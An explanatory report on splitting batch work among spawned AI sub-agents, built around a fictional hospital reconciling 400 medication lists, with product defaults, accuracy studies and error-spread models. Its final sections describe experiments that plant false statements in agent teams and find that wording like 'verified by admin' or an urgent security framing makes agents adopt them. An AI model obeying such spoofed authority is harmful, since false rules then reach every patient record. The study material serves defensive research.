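# Delegating batch work to spawned AI agents: how errors and unauthorised actions spread, and how they are limited

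## How an agent hands a batch of work to agents it starts

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop: the model plans a step, uses a tool to carry it out, observes the result and plans again. The tools may be a database query, a web search, or a form that writes to a patient's record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop, so a model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) adds a check to the loop, in which software validates each proposed action before it runs.

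Some agents have a tool that starts, or spawns, other agents while a task is running. The agent that uses it is the parent agent (many papers call it an orchestrator), and each agent it starts is a sub-agent, or worker. The parent gives each sub-agent a brief, which contains the instructions and data for its part of the job. A batch is a set of similar items that the agents process in one run. Depth is the number of handoffs between the first agent and the last sub-agent in a chain. It is 1 when the sub-agents do all their own work, and 2 when they start agents of their own. Reid and colleagues note that a single specification can run as many instances, each with its own context, so a parent and its sub-agents can be the same kind of agent.

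Programmers already work this way. In March 2026 Willison (2026) listed seven coding tools that support sub-agents. The practice is newer elsewhere. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found coding tools starting worker agents in parallel but few organisations that had deliberately connected agents for other work. Health care is further behind. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* and found that most research still takes place on benchmarks and in controlled tests.

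The hospital in the running example is fictional. Its record system fails overnight, and staff chart on paper. When the system comes back, 400 patients have medication lists that may no longer match what they are taking. Someone must reconcile each list before morning rounds by comparing it with the paper charts and current orders and correcting it where they disagree. The hospital gives the job to a parent agent, which starts 20 sub-agents and gives each one 20 lists.

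A night manager has clear reasons to hand the lists to agents. If each list takes a pharmacist ten minutes, 400 lists take almost 67 hours. If rounds start in five hours, the hospital needs 14 pharmacists doing nothing else, and at night it may have only two. The lists also look alike, so an instruction that works on one seems likely to work on the rest, and handing over 400 takes hardly more effort than handing over one. These are reasons to delegate, but whether the agents will get the lists right depends on how well the task can be split.

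A wrong rule in the brief reaches every sub-agent, and one flaw can repeat identically across many instances. Reid and colleagues contrast this with a workforce of independently minded employees. A sub-agent can also open or change something that nobody authorised it to touch.

### One run, from backlog to report

This section describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex, OpenAI's, delegate work, because both have detailed public documentation. A hospital's agents would reach the records through different tools, but they would also need briefs, contexts and returned reports. The context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, is the key factor at each step, because a sub-agent can't use information that is neither in its window nor accessible through its tools.

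**Reading the backlog.** Before it starts any sub-agents, the parent has the list of 400 patients and whatever the staff have told it. It probably should not read 400 full charts, which would crowd its context window with detail it needs only once. Anthropic's main reason for using sub-agents is to avoid this, since a sub-agent does the bulky reading in its own window and returns only a summary. In Claude Code, an ordinary sub-agent starts without the parent's conversation with the user or the contents of the files the parent has read.

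The parent agent can group the medication lists by ward, surname or apparent complexity. Anthropic recommends parallel sub-agents for work whose parts do not depend on each other, and medication lists mostly qualify because one patient's drugs are seldom relevant to another's. Each sub-agent receives 20 names and has no information about the other 380 patients unless its brief mentions them.

**Writing the briefs.** In Claude Code, the parent agent writes a brief that summarises the task, and the sub-agent works from it. Even when the user picks a sub-agent by name, the user's words go to the parent, which writes the brief. Sub-agents also load some standing material automatically, chiefly the project's instruction files, but two of the built-in ones skip those files to save time. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach those two. Suppose a nurse has told the parent that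 Ward 6 recorded its 2 a.m. doses on a separate sheet. If the parent leaves that out of the brief, the sub-agent for Ward 6 will reconcile 20 lists without that information and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Claude Code has one exception, the fork, which is a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation so far. A fork for Ward 6 would have the nurse's remark and everything else said that night. Forks suit tasks that would need too much background in a written brief.

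Each sub-agent needs tools when it starts, and in the hospital example it also needs a credential that opens the records, often the parent's own. Claude Code sub-agents inherit the parent's tools by default, including connections to outside services, except for a few that the product withholds. One of those is the tool for asking the user questions, so a sub-agent that cannot tell whether a handwritten dose reads 5 mg or 50 mg has no direct way to ask the nurse who wrote it. It can flag the doubt in its report or guess. Permission requests do reach the user, in the main session, with the name of the sub-agent that needs the answer. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, except that when nobody is watching the run, an action that needs fresh approval fails and the error goes back to the parent.

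**Collecting the results.** A sub-agent's tool results stay in its own context window. Its siblings do not receive them, and the parent receives only the final report. Claude Code adds a header marking that report as the sub-agent's words, which do not carry the user's authority. It also saves the full transcript to a file, kept for 30 days by default, so a person can check which charts the sub-agent opened.

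Twenty detailed reports, covering 400 patients line by line, can fill the parent's context window, which delegation was meant to keep free. Anthropic warns of this problem when there are many sub-agents. But if the reports are short, the parent learns little more from each than "20 lists reconciled, three changed". A fixed format helps because a program can store and count the results without passing them all through a model. Both companies let the operator require structured output with named fields, such as patient, drug, old dose, new dose and source.

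**Retrying failures.** When an error such as a dropped connection or a reached usage limit ends a background sub-agent in Claude Code, Claude Code marks the sub-agent as failed and passes the parent the error and the sub-agent's last output. The parent can then resume that sub-agent with its full history or start a new one with no history.

That choice matters most when the sub-agent has already changed something. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a scripted form of delegation in which an agent whose output stalls for long enough restarts automatically from the same prompt. The new attempt does not have the old transcript, but files that the old attempt changed stay changed. In the hospital example, if a sub-agent stalled after correcting eight of its 20 lists, the new attempt would find eight corrected lists and no account of who corrected them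 or why. If the brief is to add a missed dose to each list, the new attempt could add it again.

Relaunching a whole scripted run can also repeat finished work. If a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, a relaunch reuses A's saved result and runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had completed. In an audit that only reads files, this just wastes time and money, but agents that write to records will write to them again on every rerun.

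**Reporting.** The parent merges the sub-agents' summaries into one account for the staff. The sub-agents have normally finished by then, and none of them receives the merged account, so they can't correct a misreading of their work. The night manager reads a summary of 20 summaries, and anyone who wants to know what happened to a particular patient has to go back to the transcript or the chart.

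### Who chooses the division

In the steps above, the parent decides how to divide the work. The division could instead be fixed in advance, which may well be better for 400 similar lists.

In the simplest arrangement, a programmer writes an ordinary loop that takes one patient at a time, inserts the data into a standard prompt and calls a model. The program determines the number of calls and what each one contains. If every call returns a single answer with no tool use, no agent is involved. Codex has an experimental feature that keeps the fixed loop but runs an agent for each item. The user supplies a table with one row per item and an instruction with blanks for the columns. Codex starts one sub-agent per row, waits for the full batch and writes the combined results to a new table. Each sub-agent must report exactly once, and Codex marks a row with an error if its sub-agent exits without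 reporting. This feature is the closest documented match to the hospital's backlog, and it would use 400 sub-agents where the parent in the example uses 20.

A parent agent that decides how to divide the work can adapt the division. It might give out the intensive-care lists five at a time because they are long, or stop after the first reports and rewrite the remaining briefs. But the plan exists only in the model's context. It can differ from one night to the next, and nobody reviews it before the work begins.

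Anthropic's scripted workflows fall between the two. The model writes a short program for the task and separate software runs it, so the script controls what runs next and stores the intermediate results. A user can read the script before approving the run, unless the session's settings skip that prompt. Anthropic suggests these workflows for jobs that need dozens to hundreds of agents. Its sample script lists the files in a folder, starts one agent per file to look for missing security checks, and drops any empty results before returning the rest. If the items were patients, that last step could leave some of them out of the results.

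Sub-agents may also divide their share of the work. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. If each of the hospital's 20 sub-agents started one checker per list, the run would have 420 sub-agents across two levels. If each checker then started 20 more, the total would be 8,420. The parent would have written only 20 of their briefs, and agents further down would have written the rest, each working only from its own brief.

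### What two products allow by default

The defaults below are those that Anthropic documented in late 2026 and OpenAI in June 2026. Users can change the numbers.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts the delegation | The model may delegate without a request | The user must ask for it |
| Sub-agents running at once | 20 | 6 |
| Greatest depth | 3 | 1 |
| What a sub-agent inherits | The parent's tools, less a short list, and its permission mode | The parent's sandbox policy (its limits on what agents may reach) |

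The hospital's 20 sub-agents would reach Claude Code's limit on agents running at once. On a plain reading of the rule, none of them could then start a checker until another had finished, because an attempt to spawn a twenty-first agent fails with an error message containing an instruction not to retry. Claude Code does not cap the total number of agents over a session. It also stops enforcing the limit of 20 when the user switches on a setting called ultracode, under which the model plans a scripted workflow for every substantial task. *Ingest*, zby's second-hand summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists separate limits for scripted workflows of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, which would still allow one agent per patient.

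Codex would run the same 20 sub-agents in batches of at most six. With one agent per row, 400 rows would take about 67 rounds, and each agent times out after 30 minutes by default. At three minutes a list, the job would take about three hours and 20 minutes, which meets the five-hour deadline but leaves little time for a second attempt. OpenAI advises users to leave the depth at 1 unless they specifically need more, because a broad instruction to delegate can cause repeated rounds of spawning with unpredictable costs.

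Anthropic has changed the limit on how deeply Claude Code sub-agents can be nested at least twice in 2026. According to *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a blog post by the vendor Claude Fast, sub-agents could not start others until 9 June, when an update allowed five levels. The default is now three. An operator who tested a batch in May and ran it again in July with the same instructions could have got a differently shaped tree of agents.

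## When splitting a batch among agents improves accuracy

A hospital could split its backlog among several agents in two ways. It could give each agent whole items, as in the running example, where every sub-agent gets 20 complete medication lists. Or several agents could share each item, with one reading the patient's paper chart, another reading the current orders and a third deciding what to change. Giving agents whole items keeps unrelated material out of their context windows, and it raised accuracy a lot in a test on clinical batches. Sharing items raised accuracy by as much as 81% on one kind of task but cut it by 39% to 70% on another. The difference seems to depend mostly on whether one agent can do its part before the others finish theirs.

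### One agent per item

Klang, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested whole items directly in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026). They gave language models mixed batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 small clinical tasks of three types. For retrieval, the model had to find abstracts in an index of about 235,000 cancer papers. For extraction, it had to pull particular fields out of a discharge note. For dosing, it had to calculate a dose from the patient's weight, body surface area or clearance (how fast the body removes a substance).

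Each batch ran in two arrangements. In the first, a single agent received all the tasks together, along with a search tool, a calculator and a tool for fetching notes, and could take up to ten turns per task. In the second, an orchestrator chose the right tool for each task, sent the task to a worker that had only that tool, and merged the replies. Each arrangement was tested with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B. Scoring software counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

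The accuracy gap between using one worker per task and using a single agent for the whole batch widened once batches passed ten tasks. As batches grew from five tasks to 80, accuracy pooled over the four models fell from 90.6% to 65.3% with one worker per task, and from 73.1% to 16.6% with a single agent. At 80 tasks, that means about 28 wrong answers with one worker per task and about 67 with a single agent. Delegation prevented more than half of the errors, but the number left would still be unacceptable on a hospital ward.

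Results differed greatly between models, which the pooled figures don't show. With five tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96% both as a single agent and with one worker per task, so delegation didn't improve its accuracy. As the batch grew, the single agent's accuracy fell to 33.9%, or about 53 wrong answers in 80. With one worker per task, accuracy never dropped below 91.4%, or at most seven wrong answers in 80.

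Klang and colleagues attribute the benefit to context. A worker receives only the text that matters for its one task, while the single agent has to find that text among everything else in the batch. Anthropic gives the same reason for using sub-agents, and the token counts fit it. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write text.) With one worker per task, GPT-4.1-mini used about 3,700 tokens for five tasks and 60,000 for 80, or roughly 750 per task at both sizes. The single agent went from 25,000 to 3.9 million. It used 156 times as many tokens for 16 times as many tasks, which is about what one would expect if it rereads its whole growing history on every turn. At 80 tasks, it used 65 times as many tokens as the separate workers combined.

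Even with one worker per task, pooled accuracy fell by 25 percentage points as the batch grew from 5 tasks to 80. The workers' context can't explain this drop, because each worker saw only its own task and had no information about how many others were running. The extra errors probably arose in the orchestrator, which had to route 80 tasks and merge 80 answers, but this is a guess because Klang and colleagues don't break the errors down by stage. If it is right, a fixed program that calls the model once per item and stores each answer in a table would be more accurate still, because ordinary code would do the routing and merging. They did not test such a program. Their result supports separate contexts for separate items, but leaves open whether using an orchestrator helped.

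The timing figures are harder to use because their unit is in doubt. For GPT-4.1-mini, Klang and colleagues report that five tasks took 9,728 seconds with workers and 3,258 seconds with a single agent, while 80 tasks took 131,603 and 361,864 seconds. The article's main text gives the unit as seconds, which would mean that the workers took 2.7 hours for five short tasks and the single agent took more than four days for 80. Milliseconds look far more plausible, giving 9.7 seconds and about six minutes. In either unit, the workers took three times as long as the single agent at five tasks and a little over a third as long at 80. The workers' time also grew almost in proportion to the number of tasks, which suggests that they ran largely one after another. A hospital that ran its sub-agents in parallel could save more time.

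Several features of the test limit how far it applies to a hospital in late 2026. The newest of the four models dates from spring 2025, and all of them were small or old for their time. With Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, many large single-agent batches failed early and returned nothing the software could score. If the software counted those as wrong, the 16.6% reflects missing answers as well as wrong ones. A current model might keep its accuracy over 80 tasks in one context, which would shrink the gap. Klang and colleagues think larger models stay more accurate when they delegate, but they assume that GPT-4.1-mini is the largest of the four. OpenAI has not published its size, so the pattern could just as well reflect newer training.

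Each worker in the comparison also had a smaller context than the single agent and one tool instead of three, so some of the gain may come from not having to choose a tool rather than from the smaller context.

The tasks were easier to score than medication lists because each had one correct answer, and safer because none of them changed a record. When a paper chart shows 5 mg and the order shows 10 mg, comparing the text can't show which dose the patient should get. Exact matching can also count a harmless difference in wording as an error, and it gives a tenfold overdose the same weight as a misspelt author's name.

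Klang and colleagues' study raises doubt about the hospital's plan to give each sub-agent 20 lists, because their single agent's accuracy began to fall before the batch size reached 20. Medication lists are more alike than the study's mixed tasks, which may make 20 in one context easier to handle. Still, the evidence favours 400 runs with one list each over 20 runs with 20 lists each.

### Several agents on one task

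When agents share a task, they learn of each other's findings only through messages, which leave things out. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement of agents and benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and limit on total reasoning, so a team of agents could do no more reasoning than one agent working alone.

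They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three sub-agents over as many as five rounds and checks their work before combining it.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the sub-agents message each other.

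A parent agent that combines its sub-agents' 20 reports without checking them is closer to an independent team than a centralised one, even though the structure looks centralised. The independent teams did worst overall.

The table gives average success rates for a single agent and a centralised team. The last column is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, so a number below 1 means the team failed less often.

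| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change | Ratio of failure rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | 1.00 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | 1.02 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | 1.03 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | 1.10 |
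| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | 1.66 |

The worst result was on PlanCraft, where independent teams had a success rate of 17.0%, a change of −70.0%. The average change across all four kinds of team and all six benchmarks was −0.3%. It was close to zero only because of the large gains on Finance-Agent, and the average over the other five benchmarks was about −15%.

Logs of individual runs show why the finance and planning results differed so much. Agents can research different parts of a merger question at the same time. In one centralised run, one sub-agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent that worked through the same sources in sequence did not study any of them deeply enough. In PlanCraft, agents craft an item in Minecraft, and each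 step changes what the next one can be. A single agent built a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate sub-agents. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages that the task barely needed.

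Only part of the work of reconciling one medication list can be split among agents. Two agents could read the paper chart and the current orders at the same time. Deciding what to change depends on both, and one change can affect the next, for example when two drugs interact. I expect little gain from three agents on a list of eight drugs, and perhaps some gain on the list of an intensive-care patient with a long paper record.

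Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, adding more agents brings little or no benefit. The table fits this loosely. Centralised teams did no better than a single agent on any of the three benchmarks where the single agent scored above 45%. On the three below that threshold, teams did much better on one, about the same on another and worse on the third, so a low single-agent score is not enough for a team to help. The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the regression, the term for the threshold effect has a p-value of 0.004 (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect), but this rises to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues account for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The term that survives this correction shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single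 agents. If the threshold is real, it counts against splitting medication lists among agents, because a hospital would not use an agent that got fewer than half of them right on its own.

Two features of the design probably make teams look worse than they would in a hospital. First, the budget was fixed at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, so each member of a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone, whereas a hospital can pay for more. Second, the teams were small, mostly three sub-agents, with a few trials of up to nine agents in all. Kim and colleagues estimate that beyond three or four agents a fixed budget leaves each one too few tokens for reasoning, but we can infer little from this about 20 sub-agents that each have their own budget and their own patients.

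Cheaper sub-agents make a larger team more affordable, but in tests on BrowseComp-Plus, a strong orchestrator did not make up for weak sub-agents. A GPT-5 orchestrator with GPT-5 nano sub-agents scored 15 percentage points below a team made up entirely of GPT-5, and a nano orchestrator with GPT-5 sub-agents scored 13 points below it. The corresponding losses with Google's models were 19 and 14 points.

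### What the 17-fold figure measures

A much-quoted claim from this research, that agents working without supervision multiply errors 17 times, comes from an earlier version with 180 combinations. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research post, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. They described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result.

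The figure is too large to be a ratio of wrong answers. In the revised paper, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

The revised paper separates two measures. The task-level measure is the ratio in the table's last column:

*A*<sub>task</sub> = *E*<sub>team</sub> / *E*<sub>single</sub>

where *E* is the share of tasks that fail. The trace-level measure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues derive from the tokens in the logs of each run. The values of 17.2 and 4.4 belong to this second measure, as do 7.8 for decentralised teams and 5.1 for hybrid ones.

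There are good reasons not to rely on the trace-level numbers. Kim and colleagues assign one value to each arrangement and use it for all six benchmarks, so the value cannot reflect the difference between finance and planning. By itself, the value did not predict success in their regression (p = 0.658). Independent teams also have the highest trace-level value, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own list of failure types. That list puts coordination failures at 0% for these teams because their agents never communicate.

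Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their pooled success rates give slightly lower numbers: 1.18 for independent teams, 1.03 for hybrid, 1.01 for centralised and 0.98 for decentralised. The ratios for single benchmarks are more useful for planning a batch, because the same arrangement can reduce failures on one benchmark and increase them on another. A centralised team on Finance-Agent failed 36.9% of the time, against 65.1% for a single agent, a ratio of 0.57. On PlanCraft it failed 71.8% of the time, against 43.2%, a ratio of 1.66.

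Checking does seem to reduce errors, though by much less than the ratio of 17 to 4 suggests. When Kim and colleagues counted factual errors, the three kinds of team in which agents review each other's work made 22.7% fewer than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams were particularly good at avoiding omissions, where an agent fails to use something already established, with a rate of 8.3% against 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. They improved less on numerical errors, with a rate of 18.3% against 20.9% to 24.1%, and hybrid teams did worse than the baseline at 26.4%. A parent that checks its sub-agents' lists might therefore catch a forgotten drug more readily than a wrong dose. Such checking doesn't help when the mistake is in the parent's own brief.

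### Newer models

Kim and colleagues also tested three models that they had not used to build their equation, but only on BrowseComp-Plus. The best team raised accuracy from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. All three teams scored about the same, so the models with weaker single agents gained most.

Independent teams again did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but they did 11% and 6% better with the two Gemini models. The equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three models, and it was wrong each time. Kim and colleagues report that the equation predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same benchmarks and models as the data used to derive it. For a model released in 2026, a hospital would learn more from running its own comparison on a few dozen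 past lists than from the equation.

### Evidence from clinical cases

Most clinical studies divide the work on one patient into stages. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for acute stroke, where doctors must quickly choose between clot-dissolving drugs, surgical removal of the clot and standard medical care. A summary agent condensed the case, a second component led the model through four diagnostic steps, and a third made it choose from four fixed answers. They tested six models with and without the framework on almost 1,800 past cases from two hospitals and on 144 published case reports.

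The framework lowered the share of cases with a hallucination (a statement that the case did not support) from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. Treatment accuracy rose for every model. For DeepSeek-R1, the strongest, it rose from 68.5% to 83.0%.

These gains are large, but little of the improvement came from dividing the work. Yan and colleagues removed the components in turn and found that step-by-step reasoning prompts added 5 to 6 percentage points to treatment accuracy, and the fixed answers added about 4. The summary agent, the part that most resembles a sub-agent, added 0.6 points. A hospital could put the reasoning steps and the fixed answers into a single prompt and probably keep most of the benefit. The summary agent helped more in classifying the cause of the stroke, adding 4.1 points, while the fixed answers lowered accuracy on that task by 5.1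 points. Even with the framework, about one case in five contained a hallucination.

Choosing the best agent for each stage does not guarantee the best team. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used 2,400 real cases of abdominal illness and split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and naming the likely disease. Teams of specialised models generally beat single agents. But a team built from the best component at each stage reached the right diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases, against 77.4% for one of the top teams, even though it scored well on the intermediate steps. A hospital that wanted separate agents to read charts, read orders and make corrections would have to test the whole chain, because agents that score well individually may not work well together.

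Other clinical results are less favourable to agents. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark by Liu, Carrero and colleagues that tested general-purpose agents on clinical decisions. The agents' accuracy gains ranged from 0.5% to 8.9%, and none was statistically significant. They used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and took two to three times as long. The gains may still be real, since a small test can miss a modest effect, but the extra tokens and time are certain. The benchmark also tested the use of agents in general, so it is more relevant to how each list is processed than to how 400 lists are distributed. Lu and colleagues also describe the MedAgentBoard benchmark, in which teams of agents did not consistently beat a single advanced model. Specialised methods without agents did better at predicting outcomes from structured patient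 records.

Tools can account for gains that people credit to agents. Lu and colleagues cite a study of 20 simulated cancer cases in which access to specialist tools raised the share of expected answers from 30.3% to 87.2%. The study did not separate the quality of the tools from how the agent coordinated them. A single agent with good access to the pharmacy system may well beat a team of agents without it.

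Lu and colleagues suggest using an agent when a case draws on several kinds of source, when the next step depends on what the last one found, and when a person can check the evidence behind the result. A medication list after an outage meets all three conditions, since an agent may have to look up a second chart if the first is illegible. Handing out the 400 lists meets none of them, so a fixed program can assign each list to its own agent. A pharmacist can then compare a sample of the answers with the charts.

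## How one mistake reaches many items, and how items go missing

An average error rate gives little idea of how bad a single night can be. If the agents get 2% of medication lists wrong, the hospital might find about eight scattered errors every night, or none for weeks and then 400 at once. Which pattern occurs depends on whether the errors have separate causes or a shared one, such as a wrong rule in the brief. In experiments, a false statement in the first agent's instructions usually reached the whole team, and reviewing agents often let it through. Checks worked much better when they drew on a trusted source and could block a message. Lists can also go missing from the batch, which the hospital can catch by comparing the patients whose lists were sent out with those whose lists came back.

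### Separate errors and shared errors

Suppose each list has a 2% chance of being wrong, and errors on different lists are unrelated, as when one sub-agent misreads a smudged dose and another skips a line. The hospital should expect 8 wrong lists out of 400 each night. The number will vary with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.8, so most nights will have between 5 and 11. More than 16 would be rare, and a night with no errors would occur about once in 3,200 nights.

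Now suppose the sub-agents make no errors of their own, but they all work from one brief, and there is a 2% chance each night that the parent puts a wrong rule in it. The rule might be to delete any drug that the paper chart doesn't mention, when the nurses charted only the drugs due overnight. If such a rule makes every list wrong, the hospital should again expect an average of 8 wrong lists a night, because 2% of 400 is 8. But all 400 lists will be wrong on about two nights in 100 and none will be wrong on the rest, so the standard deviation is 56.

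One formula covers both cases and everything between them. Let *N* be the number of lists, *p* the chance that any given list is wrong, and *W* the number of wrong lists. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between errors on two different lists, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the lists are always right or wrong together. Each list contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Each list also forms a pair with each of the *N* − 1 others, and every such pairing adds *ρp*(1 − *p*). The total is:

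Var(*W*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The standard deviation is the square root of this. With *N* = 400 and *p* = 0.02, the part before the square brackets is 7.84, and *ρ* determines the rest.

| Cause of the errors | *ρ* | Expected wrong lists | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate slips on single lists | 0 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Faults in single briefs, each spoiling one sub-agent's 20 lists | 0.048 (average over all pairs) | 8 | 12.5 |
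| A mixture of separate and shared causes | 0.1 | 8 | 17.9 |
| One wrong rule that spoils every list | 1 | 8 | 56 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance about 41 times as large as with independent errors, because the formula multiplies the correlation by 399. If the hospital increases the batch to 4,000 lists, the standard deviation falls from 35% of the expected number to 11% when errors are independent. With *ρ* = 0.1, it stays at about 2.2 times the expected number, however many lists the hospital adds.

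The formula gives the spread of the results but not their full distribution, so it can't show how likely a night with 100 wrong lists would be. The hospital would also have to estimate *ρ* from past runs that a pharmacist had checked. Even so, the calculation shows a weakness in giving each list its own agent, the plan that the accuracy evidence favours. The 400 agents would still work from the same prompt and share its faults.

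Shared errors are at least easy to find. If 2% of lists are wrong independently, a pharmacist who checks 20 at random has only a one-in-three chance of finding any error. If a wrong rule has spoiled all 400, the pharmacist will find the error in the first list, provided they check it against the charts and not the brief. This is the main argument for running a small test batch first.

### What a handoff loses

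Suppose an instruction has a 95% chance of being passed on correctly at each handoff. After three handoffs, the greatest depth that Claude Code allows by default, the chance that it is still correct is 0.95³, or about 86%, so about one instruction in seven would be missing or changed. A brief usually contains several instructions, and the chance that all of them are passed on correctly is lower. With ten instructions, it is 60% after one handoff and 21% after three.

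The 95% is an illustration, and the very simple model behind it assumes that every handoff is equally risky, that losses are independent, and that no later agent restores what an earlier one dropped. Real systems can do better, because a program that copies the instructions word for word loses none of them, and a sub-agent that can open the original request can recover a missing detail.

To study errors at handoffs, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify the messages in 824 logs of agents working together. The most common errors (36.8%) were corrupted values that the next agent took as fact, such as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. Missing data made up 29.1%, a category that would include the nurse's remark about Ward 6 if the parent left it out. Another 27.3% were unclear references, as when two patients have the same surname, and the remaining 6.8% came from giving a task to an agent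 unsuited to it. These percentages are shares of the errors found, so they don't measure how often handoffs fail and can't replace the 95%.

Agents can also lose information on its way back to the parent. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on difficult science questions in which at least one agent had the right answer in 95.5% of cases, but the team's final answer was right in only 87.4%. In about 8% of cases, the team had the right answer and discarded it. A parent that merges conflicting reports on a patient could also discard the correct one.

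### Experiments that plant an error

Early research on these failures was mostly descriptive. The best-known example is MAST, a classification that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025 after studying more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks (software kits for building teams of agents). It sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. MAST gave researchers a common vocabulary, but a list of observed failures can't show how far a given fault will spread or whether the agents will recover from it. Later researchers have tried to trace each failure to the agent responsible, and several groups now plant faults deliberately and observe the effects.

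Chen and colleagues planted five faults from MAST in a chain of sums in which each stage used the previous stage's result. A single Claude model performed every stage, so the experiment simulated a team. They ran each fault 30 times, then repeated the test with the same calculation presented as a loan application.

| Planted fault | Correct final result, plain sums | Correct final result, loan application |
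| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Sub-agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

The difference probably arises because the model can easily detect a failed tool and do the sum by hand, but a false number looks like any other. Two other Claude models produced nearly the same pattern on the plain sums, although Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs. Retrying didn't help with the last three faults, because the new attempt started from the same false information. If the hospital's brief contains a wrong rule, running the batch again will probably produce the same wrong lists.

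Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the chain from three stages to seven. The last three faults in the table corrupted every later stage at every length. With the runs with ambiguous instructions included, the average number of corrupted stages rose from 0.9 to 4.7. Much of that growth follows from the design, as they acknowledge, because a stage that uses a wrong number will produce another wrong number unless the model flags it. The result is still a useful correction to the 95% model, because a chain that loses true instructions can carry a false value to the end.

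In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave real teams of agents one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's instructions in each of six frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on it, even though some of those teams had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

In the two frameworks where a central agent hands out work, as the hospital's parent does, a false statement planted in the central agent reached 100% of the team. When it was planted in a worker, it reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. So a mistake by one ward's sub-agent will probably stay on that ward, while a mistake by the parent can reach all 20 wards. A pharmacist with ten minutes to spare before the run is likely to prevent more harm by reading the brief than by studying one sub-agent's work in detail.

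The wording of the false claim also mattered. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare claim as an ordinary message, it corrupted the final result in under 12% of runs in nearly every setting. When they added a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the rate rose to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. Presenting the claim as an urgent security fix had a similar effect. A parent agent's brief already has authority, and in a hospital recovering from an outage it may also be urgent.

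Their mathematical model treats a false statement like an infection. In each round, an agent adopts the statement from each connected agent that has already adopted it with probability *β*, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability *δ*. The statement spreads at first if:

*βλ* > *δ*

where *λ* measures how strongly the agents' connections feed back into one another. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who receives messages from whom.) When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their data, *δ* was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped a false statement once they had adopted it. The condition is useful for teams that exchange messages over many rounds. It is a poor guide to the hospital's run, where the parent sends each brief once and the sub-agents stop after reporting. There is no feedback in that arrangement, so *λ* is zero and the condition predicts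 no growth, yet a wrong rule still reaches all 20 sub-agents in one step.

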